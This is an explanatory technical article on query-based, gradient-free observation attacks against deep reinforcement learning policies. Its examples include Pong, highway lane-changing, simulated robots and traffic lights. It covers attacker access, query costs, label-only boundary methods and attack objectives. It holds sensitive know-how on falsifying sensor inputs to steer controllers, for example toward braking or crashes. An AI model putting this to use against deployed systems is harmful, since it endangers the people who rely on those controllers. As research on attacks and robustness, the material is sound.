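# Query-based zeroth-order observation attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies

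## Observation attacks on trained policies and the attacker without gradients

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, by trial and error, to choose actions such as moves in a video game, lane changes on a motorway, or torques for a robot's joints. An observation attack makes small changes to the trained network's input, such as pixels or sensor readings, to make it choose bad actions, without altering the network itself. In a query-based zeroth-order attack, the attacker cannot see inside the network, but can search for a harmful change by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. In optimisation, "zeroth-order" methods use only a function's values, not its derivatives.

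### The task and the policy

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) uses a version of Pong with three actions (up, down and stand still). The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 during play. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

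The network receives an observation of the game's state rather than the state itself. Here the observation is the last four screen frames, each 80 by 80 grey pixels, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The game internally stores a handful of numbers, such as the positions of the ball and paddles, and the network receives 25,600 pixel values instead. Many papers write s for both the state and the observation, which is harmless unless an attacker changes only one of them.

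A policy, written π, is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. The victim of an attack is a trained policy whose weights no longer change. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , where γ is the discount factor. Researchers often report the undiscounted sum instead, which is between −21 and +21 in the standard Atari version of Pong.

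The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates this value for every available action, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

### A false reading in a true world

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write one step of an attacked episode in a form that fits nearly all the work in this field. With h for the sensor that turns states into observations and δ for the attacker's perturbation:

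oₜ = h(sₜ),  aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The perturbation appears only in the middle expression. The environment transitions from the true state sₜ, so altering the pixels of an Atari frame does not move the ball in the simulator. The attack has an effect at step t only if δₜ changes the policy's action. When it does, the paddle ends up in a different position, and later observations, even unperturbed ones, come from a game that has gone differently.

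In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, Zhang, Azad and colleagues trained a DQN to drive on a simulated highway. It observes the positions and velocities of its own car and neighbouring cars, and can change lane left or right, accelerate, decelerate or do nothing. The reward favours speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, and subtracts 1 for a collision. An attacker who falsifies the speed reading for the car ahead does not change that car's actual speed. Without an attack, the policy averaged a reward of 310.58 per episode over 100 episodes. When the readings were perturbed to try to make it accelerate instead of changing lanes, it averaged 108.22.

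Neural networks are only part of the reason policies are vulnerable to these attacks. Their outputs can jump when their inputs barely change, but even a policy without a network can fail when an observation is slightly wrong, despite being optimal when observations are accurate. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in a small grid world. The agent used a table of the best action for every square and reached its goal without difficulty. When an adversary misreported its position by one square, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap.

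### The bound ε

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that the problem becomes trivial with no limit on δ, because the attacker could substitute any screen. They therefore define a set of permitted false observations for each state. The set is usually given by ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no input value may change by more than ε.

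How large a perturbation ε allows depends on the units. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks policies that control simulated robots from camera images. It scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 and allows changes of up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Fan and colleagues apply the bound to raw sensor values, with ε from 0.01 to 0.20 on four simulated robot tasks but only 0.003 to 0.007 on a driving task. Values of ε can therefore be compared within a task, but rarely across tasks. Some attacks do not enforce a bound. In the lane-changing work, Zhang and colleagues stated a limit of 10% deviation in any sensor value, but their optimiser had no hard constraint, and they tuned its settings until the perturbations stayed about that small.

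### The white-box baseline

An attacker who holds the network's weights can compute a harmful perturbation in one step. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took the fast gradient sign method, which already existed for image classifiers, and applied it to policies:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, x the observation, θ the network's weights and y the policy's output, a weighting over the possible actions. The loss J is the cross-entropy between y and a distribution that puts all its weight on the policy's highest-weighted action, so J rises as that action loses weight. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which J changes as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that increases J. The method assumes that the victim plays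 well, because otherwise steering it away from its highest-weighted action might not harm its performance.

A linear function shows why such small changes are enough. If the output is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the best perturbation within the bound is ε·sign(w), and it shifts the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Every input contributes to that sum, and the Atari policies in these experiments had 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 inputs. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as if it were linear near x, an approximation that is often good enough.

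A DQN needs an extra step because it outputs a single action. A tiny change in the input nearly always leaves that action unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues got around this by using a softmax to turn the Q-values into smooth probabilities, but only when computing the attack.

The experiments covered four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the perturbation disappears when the frames are converted to that format, and an attacker who could only alter 8-bit frames could not deliver it. Other experiments limited the total change instead, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot. On one Pong frame, the resulting perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy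 missed.

A black-box attacker chooses ε, intercepts x, and can compute J whenever the victim returns scores for the actions. The attacker can't compute ∇ₓJ exactly, because that requires backpropagating through the network, which takes θ. This matters somewhat less because the formula uses only the gradient's sign. By the linear argument above, an estimate with the correct sign on the inputs where the gradient is largest in magnitude does most of the damage that the exact gradient would, even if the estimated magnitudes are poor.

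### Three ways to do without it

An attacker without the victim's gradients can use those of another network. The attacker trains a substitute policy on the same task, computes a perturbation against it, and applies that perturbation to the victim. In 2017, Huang and colleagues tested substitutes trained from different random starting weights and others trained with a different algorithm. The victim's returns still fell substantially in most games, but they fell less when the attacker knew less. Later attacks need less access. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019), the attackers cannot interact with the victim's environment. They only eavesdrop on the victim's actions and rewards, and they train their substitutes on related tasks. The attack by Fan and colleagues sends the victim no queries and uses only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour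 per victim and training in a matching simulator. It beat every rival with the same access in 12 of 15 test conditions.

A substitute policy's gradients need not match the victim's. Yu and Sun note in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that transfer from one policy to another "is not always guaranteed", and an attacker who never queries the victim cannot know beforehand whether it will work.

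In a query-based zeroth-order attack, the attacker submits slightly altered copies of the current observation to the victim policy and compares the outputs. The attacker then either estimates the gradient from the differences or keeps whichever alteration does the most harm. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this kind of gradient estimation from attacks on image classifiers. It needs no substitute model, but Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, report that it takes hundreds to thousands of queries for each perturbed observation, compared with one forward and one backward pass through the network for the fast gradient sign method.

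A query-based attack can be as strong as a white-box one. Huang and colleagues' 2025 comparison of attacks on robot control from camera images included a query-based attack that used 400 queries per step. On a running task, it reduced the victim's reward from 859 to 52, while two white-box attacks with exact gradients left rewards of 151 and 29. Not all query-based attacks are this effective. On a reaching task, a different one that used 202 queries per step left the victim's reward at 870.7 out of 870.9, while the 400-query attack left 2.7.

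The remaining way is to train an attacking policy whose actions are perturbations and whose reward is the victim's reward with the sign flipped. In their 2021 work on learned adversaries, Zhang and colleagues treat a fixed victim as part of the environment. The attacker chooses a perturbation, the victim reacts, and a reward and a new state follow. This is again a Markov decision process, so ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle it without any gradient from the victim. Its optimal policy is the worst perturbation rule that this victim could face. On two simulated walking robots, a strong earlier attack had cut the victim's reward to under a tenth of normal, though it stayed positive. The trained attacker made the robots run the wrong way and collect a large negative reward.

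Training the attacking policy takes many environment steps and queries, and it scales badly to images. At 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, the policy has to choose 21,168 numbers at every step. In the 2025 comparison, an attacker of this type used 4 million environment steps and as many victim queries, and the victim still earned a reward of 272 on the running task. Once trained, the attacker needs no further queries. It can also learn from rewards alone, so it works when the victim's outputs are hidden and the only feedback is the return of each episode. The attacker then can't compare the victim's outputs at a single step and has to learn from whole episodes.

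### What the attacker is able to do

At every step, the query-based attacker must be able to intercept the observation before it reaches the policy, submit queries, and replace the true observation with the altered one before the policy acts. The attacker does not change the policy's weights or the physical state. In Behzadan and Munir's Pong setting, for instance, the attacker can change the pixels but not the score.

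Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain these powers through a virus in the software that processes the camera's images, or by interfering with a wireless link between the robot and the computer that controls it. The lane-changing study assumes that the attacker has already compromised the car and can falsify every sensor's readings from startup to shutdown. It does not address how the attacker got in.

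Time is the tighter constraint. The search has to finish before the policy acts, so the attacker must either work faster than the victim samples its input or delay the observation. Behzadan and Munir's Pong supplies eight frames a second, so an attacker making 400 queries per frame would have about 0.3 milliseconds for each. Xiao and colleagues class their own frame-by-frame gradient-estimation attacks as too slow for real time. A simulator can be paused between steps until the search finishes, unlike a moving car. The attacker also needs a way to query the policy, such as an interface to it or a copy of it, without the car or robot carrying out the actions it returns.

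## What counts as a query and what the policy gives back

A query is one input submitted to the victim policy, together with the output it returns. Fan and colleagues count every run the attacker makes of the victim, whether to train the attacker's own models or to search for a perturbation. They exclude runs the victim performs anyway as it drives or flies. By this definition, white-box attacks also use queries, because computing each gradient requires running the network. Huang and colleagues, for example, list three white-box attacks at 20 queries per step in their 2025 comparison.

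### Executed and off-trajectory queries

A query uses up a time step only if the car or robot carries out the action the policy returns, which makes it an executed query. In an off-trajectory query, the attacker reads the action and discards it, so the environment stays in the same state.

Suppose a driving policy chooses an action ten times a second while the car travels at 30 metres per second. To learn how the steering output responds to a small error in the measured gap to the car ahead, the attacker needs outputs for two values of the gap, with everything else equal. If the car executes the first output, it moves three metres before the attacker can submit the second input. The traffic situation has then changed, so the attacker can't separate the effect of the false reading from the effect of the car's movement. A thousand executed queries would take 100 seconds and three kilometres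 of road.

An attacker can make a thousand off-trajectory queries within one time step in two ways. The first is to query a copy of the policy, perhaps running many queries at once on faster hardware, and send the car only the finished perturbation. The second is to query the car's own policy after a sensor reading arrives and before the car acts on it, which in this example leaves 0.1 milliseconds per query. Without a copy or such a gap, the attacker gets one query per time step, and the car acts on the result. Querying a copy is useful only if its weights are unreadable, for example because it is sealed inside a device the attacker has bought. If the weights were readable, the attacker could compute exact gradients instead of estimating them from queries.

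Some applications leave more time. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sepsis treatment in intensive care, where there may be a delay between recording the patient's data and carrying out the recommended treatment. In *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026), the attacker intercepts camera images on their way to robot-arm policies trained to predict future images as well as movements. The attacker submits one clean and sixteen perturbed versions of an image to the policy, then passes on an altered image. The policy answers each query with several consecutive actions, so one search covers several time steps. The searches still took seconds rather than milliseconds, which did not matter in a simulator.

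A single query total may not show which kinds of query an attack uses. Huang and colleagues separately count environment steps in training, victim queries in training, and victim queries per step during the attack. Their attack, SEBA, trains a network that produces perturbations directly, so it needs no victim queries during the attack. Training on the simulated robots took 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 victim queries. Of those queries, 640,000 were off-trajectory, because a learned model of the environment, rather than the simulator, supplied the consequences of the actions. Without that model, environment steps rose to 800,000, the same as the number of victim queries.

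### From Q-values down to the return

The most informative output is a number for every action, such as the five Q-values of the lane-changing DQN. A small change to one speed reading shifts all five slightly, and the attacker can see which rose and which fell. Action probabilities carry nearly the same information. If a softmax with temperature τ produced them, then log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/τ, so the attacker can recover every difference between Q-values up to a constant factor. But the probabilities barely change when one action dominates. At a probability of 0.9999, raising log(pᵢ/pⱼ) by 0.01 moves the probability by about a millionth, and an interface that rounds to four decimal places would show no change.

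Some policies return a continuous action vector. In the lane-changing study by Zhang and colleagues, the second victim is trained with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and returns an acceleration and a steering value, each between −1 and 1. A small change to the input usually changes both. The attacker learns how much the steering changed but not how much that change matters, because the policy returns no score. If the network's raw output lies well beyond full braking, small perturbations leave the reported value at −1. Software that processes the network's output can have the same effect. Fan and colleagues, for example, treat a speed filter in their driving task as part of the victim.

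When a policy returns only its chosen discrete action, a small change to the observation usually leaves the answer unchanged. With five actions, one answer can carry at most log₂5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and it usually carries almost none because the attacker can predict it. The attacker gets information only from queries near a boundary where one action replaces another.

Some policies return one action drawn at random. *Execute Order 66* (2022), a paper on poisoning training data, notes that policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, output a probability distribution and sample from it. The attacker in that paper has the weights, and therefore the whole distribution, but a black-box attacker may see only the sampled action. If a perturbation raises the probability of braking from 0.70 to 0.71, a black-box attacker needs about 17,000 samples from each of the original and perturbed inputs to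 detect the difference at two standard errors.

This makes the ranking depend on the number of queries. With only a handful, a sampled action is less useful to the attacker than a deterministic one, because the attacker can't tell a real change from chance. With a very large number, it is more useful, because the frequencies of the sampled actions converge on the policy's action probabilities, which change smoothly with the input. Repeating a query to a deterministic policy returns the same action and adds no information.

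The return gives the attacker the least information, because it is one number for a whole episode of executed queries and does not show which of hundreds of perturbations lowered it. If the perturbations change no action, the return does not change either, apart from chance. An attacker who sees the reward at each step, as the attacker in Huang and colleagues' work does during training, learns somewhat more.

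### Finding a slope from labels alone

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to attack an image classifier that returns only its chosen label. For a policy, the label would be the action. Behind the label is a hidden score difference

S(x) = (highest score of any other label) − (score of the original label)

and the attacker sees only its sign. Write φ(x) = +1 if the label at x differs from the label at the true input x*, and −1 if it does not. One query gives one value of φ. The method looks for the point closest to x* where φ = +1. It starts by mixing more and more random noise into x* until the label changes, and then repeats three steps.

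1. The attacker runs a binary search along the line between x* and the current point. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the interval that contains the boundary. For Euclidean distance, Chen and colleagues stop at a fraction d^(−3/2) of the starting interval, where d is the number of inputs. An Atari stack of 28,224 pixel values would need 23 queries.
2. At the resulting point x, just beside the boundary, the attacker adds B random vectors of length δ and computes g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b, where each u_b has length 1. Seen closely enough, a smooth boundary is almost flat, so about half of the vectors land on each side. The sum adds those that land on the changed side and subtracts the rest. Their components along the boundary cancel on average, and what remains points straight across it, in the direction of the gradient of S.
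3. The attacker moves from x along g, deeper into the region where the label has changed, and halves the step if it overshoots. The next binary search starts there and usually ends closer to x*.

The second step works only near the boundary. Further away, every φ has the same sign, and g is the average of random vectors. Since the binary search always stops slightly to one side of the boundary, Chen and colleagues also subtract the mean of the φ values, which makes g less noisy. When the bound applies to each input value separately, they step along the sign of g instead of g itself. An attacker with a fixed ε succeeds if the closest point found is within ε of the original input.

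On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 3,072 values each, about 70% of HopSkipJump's perturbations were within 8/255 per pixel after 1,000 queries. The earlier Boundary Attack, which makes random moves and keeps those that preserve the wrong label, needed 20,000 queries to do as well. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, HopSkipJump had not converged after 25,000 queries. A stack of Atari frames falls between the two in size, and an attacker would have to repeat the search at every attacked time step. The smallest perturbation that changes the policy's action may also lead to a harmless action, so the attacker may need to force a particular one. On CIFAR-10, forcing a particular label took 2,000 to 5,000 queries, compared with 1,000 for any wrong label.

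### When the label is a random draw

Binary search depends on every answer being right, because a wrong answer makes it discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary, and it never goes back. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that 23 answers are all right is only 31%. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) randomly corrupted 5% of the labels in an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, and the median perturbation that HopSkipJump needed grew from 0.006 to 0.022. Taking a majority vote over three repeated queries brought it back to 0.007, but with 10% of the labels corrupted, the median was 0.013 even with the vote.

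PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical model of the answers. Along the line to x*, it assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = ν + (1 − 2ν) σ(s(x − z))

Here x is the position on the line, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve, and ν is the rate of errors that can occur at any position. The attacker starts with a broad range of possible values for z, s and ν, queries the position that is expected to narrow that range most, and updates the estimates by Bayes' rule. The attacker stops searching the line when another query on it would save less than one query in the next step.

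The fitted curve then determines how many random vectors the estimate of g needs:

n ≈ C²/(1 − C²) · (d − 1)/α²

C is the desired cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The factor α measures how informative one answer is. At a sharp boundary, α equals (1 − 2ν)√(2/π), where ν is the error rate, so a 10% error rate raises the number of queries, n, by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.6. A shallow curve raises n far more. At high noise levels, an attack could need a million queries.

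By the same formula, reaching a cosine of 0.5 for an Atari stack would take about 14,800 queries, even without noise. The 100 vectors that HopSkipJump uses in its first round would give a cosine of about 0.05, which is only slightly better than a random direction. The method makes progress by repeating the round many times.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention that such random outputs occur in reinforcement learning, and one of their noise models samples a label from the softmax probabilities, just as a stochastic policy samples an action. But their experiments, like those of Chen and colleagues, are all on images. A limited literature search found no published use of HopSkipJump or PopSkipJump against a policy, although Schott and colleagues include the Boundary Attack in their survey of attacks on reinforcement learning agents. Crossing the decision boundary may also be the wrong goal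 when the policy is stochastic, because lowering the probability of the right action from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the victim deviate four times as often, even though that action remains the most likely.

### Memory, stacked frames and hidden Q-values

Everything so far assumes that the same input gives the same answer, or at least the same distribution of answers. A policy with memory breaks this assumption. It carries a hidden state h from step to step:

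(aₜ, hₜ) = π(oₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Each query overwrites h, so two successive queries can differ in memory as well as observation, and the attacker can't tell which difference changed the action. To avoid this, the attacker can save hₜ₋₁ and restore it before every query. This is simple with a copy whose state the attacker can save and load, but impossible through an interface that accepts only observations. If the interface also allows restarts, the attacker can rebuild the hidden state by replaying every observation the victim has received, including the earlier perturbed ones. At step 500, each candidate then requires 500 submissions, and a search over a thousand candidates requires half a million. Repeated sampling, as in PopSkipJump, needs the same restoration before every draw. Without restoration, querying the live victim would also leave a thousand false readings in its memory as it continues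 driving. These readings might well cause a crash, but the crash wouldn't result from the perturbation the attacker was searching for.

Stacked frames are a milder form of memory. An Atari policy with a four-frame stack has already received three of the frames by the time the attacker sees the newest. An attacker who intercepts single frames can therefore change only 7,056 of the 28,224 input values. This makes the search smaller, but by the linear argument for small perturbations, the newest frame can supply only about a quarter of the possible shift if the gradient is spread evenly over the stack. However, a perturbed frame stays in the stack for the next three decisions. Each query must include the older frames as the victim received them, with their perturbations. If the stack is inside the victim, the attacker can restore it by resubmitting the three old frames before each candidate,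 which takes four submissions per query. An attacker who intercepts the input after stacking can change all four frames at every step, but this is a stronger assumption because it lets the attacker rewrite frames that the policy has already received.

A value-based agent can also return an action without its Q-values. In the lane-changing study, this would affect only one of the two victims. The attacker's objective for the DQN uses the difference between the Q-values of the target action and the original action, while the objective for the DDPG victim uses only the action vector. In the study's pseudocode, the car gets its action from the software library's standard prediction call, which returns only the chosen action. An attacker limited to that call could run the attack on the DDPG victim unchanged, but could not compute the objective for the DQN. Replacing the Q-values with the chosen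 action would give a function that is constant until the action switches, so the attacker would have to use a label-only method or train an imitation of the victim on its actions. This would be harder if the DQN still took occasional random actions, as it does in training, since a 5% error rate was enough to break HopSkipJump, a label-only method.

### What each study assumes the attacker can read

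The term "black-box" covers all of these levels of access, as well as some attacks that make no queries. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to mean that the attacker has no information about the target policy and must rely on a substitute. In *Less is More* (2024), an attack on driving policies, the attacker sees the agent's observations and actions, and trains its own policy to choose when to attack and which action to induce. Xiao and colleagues use the term both for attacks that transfer without a query and for attacks that read Q-values. Two black-box results are therefore comparable only if the attackers had access to the same information.

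More access to a policy does not always let an attacker do more damage. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) tests attackers who send false vehicle reports to a traffic light's controller. Its measure of harm is about 5 seconds without an attack. An attacker who sees only the traffic on one approach and trains a surrogate policy raises it to 15 or 16 seconds. A white-box attacker limited to reports it could actually send raises it to about 17, as does a rule that inflates every report to the maximum without any knowledge of the controller. Only a white-box attacker without that limit does much more harm, at 56 seconds, so the limit on reports mattered more in this test than access to the policy.

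| Study | Victims | What the attacker reads from the victim | What else the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2017 (transfer attacks) | Atari games | Nothing | The training environment, for substitute policies |
| Xiao and colleagues (query-based attacks) | Atari games, driving, locomotion | Policy outputs, including Q-values for imitation and for choosing frames | No weights or architecture |
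| Qu and colleagues | Atari games | Action probabilities, from an added softmax for the DQN | Control of a few pixels in selected frames |
| Zhang and colleagues, lane changing | Highway driving | Q-values (DQN) or the action vector (DDPG) | Control of every sensor reading |
| *Less is More* | Driving | Chosen actions | The agent's observations |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 (SEBA) | Locomotion and other control from images, Atari games | Actions | Environment steps and their rewards during training |
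| Li and colleagues | Robot manipulation | Action chunks, and in one version the predicted future images | Control of the camera image |
| Fan and colleagues | Simulated robots, driving | Nothing through queries | 20 recorded safe episodes and a matching simulator |
| *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* | Traffic lights | The signal phase | Traffic on the attacker's own approach |

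## What the attacker maximises at a single step

The attacker wants the lowest possible return over the whole episode:

min over δ₀, δ₁, δ₂, … of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε at every step

The attacker can't compute this sum at step t. An off-trajectory query shows what the policy would do, but not what would happen afterwards, and later rewards also depend on perturbations the attacker has not chosen yet. Most query-based attacks therefore maximise a surrogate objective, a quantity the attacker can compute from the policy's output at one step. White-box attackers also use surrogates, but for a different reason. *CIVA* (2026), an attack on agents that learn a model of their visual environment, uses them because the attacker cannot differentiate the reward through the environment.

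### Objectives for discrete actions

Qu and colleagues maximise the margin between the best other action and the original one. Write x for the true observation, pⱼ(x) for the probability of action j, and k for the action with the highest probability at x. The margin is

M(δ) = max_{j≠k} pⱼ(x + δ) − p_k(x + δ)

If the probabilities at x are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the margin starts at 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, and the attacker tries to raise it above zero.

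Qu and colleagues prove that a positive margin guarantees a changed action, provided the victim always takes its most probable action. If M(δ) > 0, some action j other than k has pⱼ(x + δ) > p_k(x + δ), so k is no longer the most probable action at x + δ and the victim takes a different one. The attacker therefore knows from the victim's answer alone that the search has succeeded, and Qu and colleagues stop searching at that point.

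A softmax keeps actions in the same order, so the theorem also holds when the attacker computes the margin from Q-values or log-probabilities. These are better for searching when one action dominates. The margin is the hidden score difference S(x) from the label-only attacks, but the attacker now sees its size as well as its sign.

A second kind of objective measures how far the whole distribution has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

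KL = Σⱼ pⱼ(x) log( pⱼ(x) / pⱼ(x + δ) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A simpler measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

A large change in the distribution need not change the action. Suppose a perturbation moves the probabilities of three actions from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The total variation distance is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.55, but the first action is still the most probable. At another state with two actions, a perturbation moves the probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). The total variation distance is 0.02 and the KL divergence is 0.0008, but the action changes. The divergence can also grow because the policy has become more certain of its original action. Earlier attacks had maximised ordinary distances between the probability vectors, and Qu and colleagues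 chose the margin instead to avoid these problems.

Against a victim that samples its action, the first perturbation would still be the more useful one.

An attacker may also want the victim to take one particular action g, such as braking. The objective is then p_g(x + δ) − max_{j≠g} pⱼ(x + δ), and by the same proof a positive value means that the victim takes g. The maximum covers every other action because a third action might overtake both g and the original action. If the victim returns Q-values, the attacker can query it once at the true observation and target the action with the lowest estimate. If it returns only probabilities, the attacker can target the least probable action, but that action does not always have a low value, because policy-gradient training can drive an action's probability close to zero even when it is only slightly worse than the best one.

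### Objectives for continuous actions

With continuous actions, almost any perturbation changes the action a little, so the attacker needs to know how much it has changed. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues consider policies that draw the action from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ. The KL divergence is then half of

D(δ) = (μ(x + δ) − μ(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(x + δ) − μ(x))

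Zhang and colleagues call the attack that maximises D the maximal action difference attack. When Σ is diagonal, D is the sum of the squared change in each action component divided by that component's variance. A change of 0.1 in a joint's torque adds 4 to D if the standard deviation is 0.05, but only 0.04 if it is 0.5. For DDPG, which returns a single action, they leave Σ out and use the plain squared distance. A black-box attacker who doesn't know Σ can do the same.

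D has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its gradient there is also zero, and small test changes around the true observation give almost no information about which direction increases D. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to their white-box gradient steps, while a query-based attacker can start from a random perturbation instead.

The attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a target action a* other than the original action and minimising ‖μ(x + δ) − a*‖², which usually has a nonzero gradient at δ = 0. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this objective with a target drawn at random near the original action. An attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of harm would choose a specific target, such as full braking.

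None of these objectives takes account of reward. An attacker with a critic, meaning a network that estimates Q-values, can minimise Q(x, μ(x + δ)) instead. The first argument is the true observation x because the attack changes the action but not the environment's current state. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier attack had used the perturbed observation in both positions, and that correcting this made it more successful. But the policy does not need the critic when it runs, so a black-box attacker will often have no access to it. PPO normally learns only V, the expected return from a state, and V(x + δ) estimates the value of the false state rather than of the action the policy takes in response to it.

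Fan and colleagues build a substitute for the critic from recorded episodes. They train one model to predict the next observation and another to score how unsafe that observation is, then choose the perturbation predicted to be least safe. Their attacker tries to raise the safety cost rather than lower the return. A more damaging attack can produce a lower total cost, because a robot that falls over at step 50 ends the episode and adds no further cost. The team therefore also reports violations per step and how often episodes end early.

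### From a changed action to a lower return

Qu and colleagues justify maximising the margin with an argument that has four steps:

1. A positive margin means that the victim takes a different action from the one it would have taken.
2. The original action was optimal, so no other action had a higher expected return.
3. By Bellman's principle of optimality, every remaining part of an optimal course of action must itself be optimal. Departing from it therefore leads to a suboptimal return.
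4. The attacker can therefore maximise the margin instead of minimising the return.

The first step is the theorem above. The second is an assumption, since Qu and colleagues simply describe the original action distribution as optimal. The third needs a small correction, because switching between two equally good actions doesn't reduce the expected return. The fourth leaves out how much each changed action reduces it.

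The performance difference lemma gives that amount. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any two policies. Define the advantage of an action as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V are the true expected returns of the unattacked victim, not its network's estimates. Then, without the scaling factor that Kakade and Langford use,

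(return under attack) − (return without attack) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the states and actions on the right come from attacked episodes. The proof takes only a few lines. In expectation, A(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Multiply by γᵗ and add up over the episode. Each +γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) cancels the −γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) from the next step, and what remains is the sum of the discounted rewards minus V(s₀). The first part is the return under attack and V(s₀) is the return without one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives an undiscounted version for episodes of fixed length.

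For a deterministic victim, V(s) is the Q-value of the action it would normally take. Changing that action therefore lowers the expected return by the difference between the two actions' Q-values, and leaving it unchanged causes no loss. If the original action is worth 10, the loss is 0.1 if the new action is worth 9.9, but 10 if the new action is worth 0. The margin is positive in both cases, but it would take a hundred changes of the first kind to do as much damage as one of the second, ignoring discounting.

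Searching on the margin also tends to find flips that barely reduce the victim's return. Suppose three actions are worth 10.0, 9.9 and 0, and the victim's estimates are about right. The 9.9 action's estimate starts closest to that of the best action, so a search that stops at the first positive margin will usually flip the victim to the 9.9 action. In Pong, many flips do little harm because the ball is far from the paddle and the victim has time to correct its position.

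If the victim is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so an attack can't raise its return. But trained policies are rarely optimal. Suppose a driving policy brakes when braking is worth 6 and changing lanes is worth 8. A perturbation that makes it change lanes raises the return by 2. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the same fact to improve policies, since performance can't fall if the new actions have a non-negative expected advantage at every state.

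Distorting a policy's observations can raise its reward in practice. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attacked a policy that had been trained to resist perturbations while controlling Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Its average episode reward was 4,292 without an attack, 4,986 with random noise on its observations, and 4,662 under the maximal action difference attack. Over 50 episodes each, both increases are too large to be chance, so the policy's ordinary actions can't have been optimal.

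The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues does contain a theorem that links divergence to return, but it only limits the damage from above. The largest possible loss is at most α times the largest total variation distance that a permitted perturbation can cause, where

α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · max|R|

and R is the reward for one step. A defender can use this, since a policy whose action probabilities hardly move can't lose much. It does not guarantee an attacker anything. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is about 19,800. A Pong score can't fall by more than 42, so the bound is informative only if the total variation distance stays below about 0.002. For a DQN that distance is either 0 or 1, and a single state where the action can flip is enough to make the bound useless.

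### Random noise as the baseline

If many flips barely reduce the agent's reward, an attack could change far more actions than random noise does and still do little more harm. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) found roughly this in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. They tested Space Invaders, Pong and Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Their agents used DQN, Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) and A2C, which learns a policy and a value function together.

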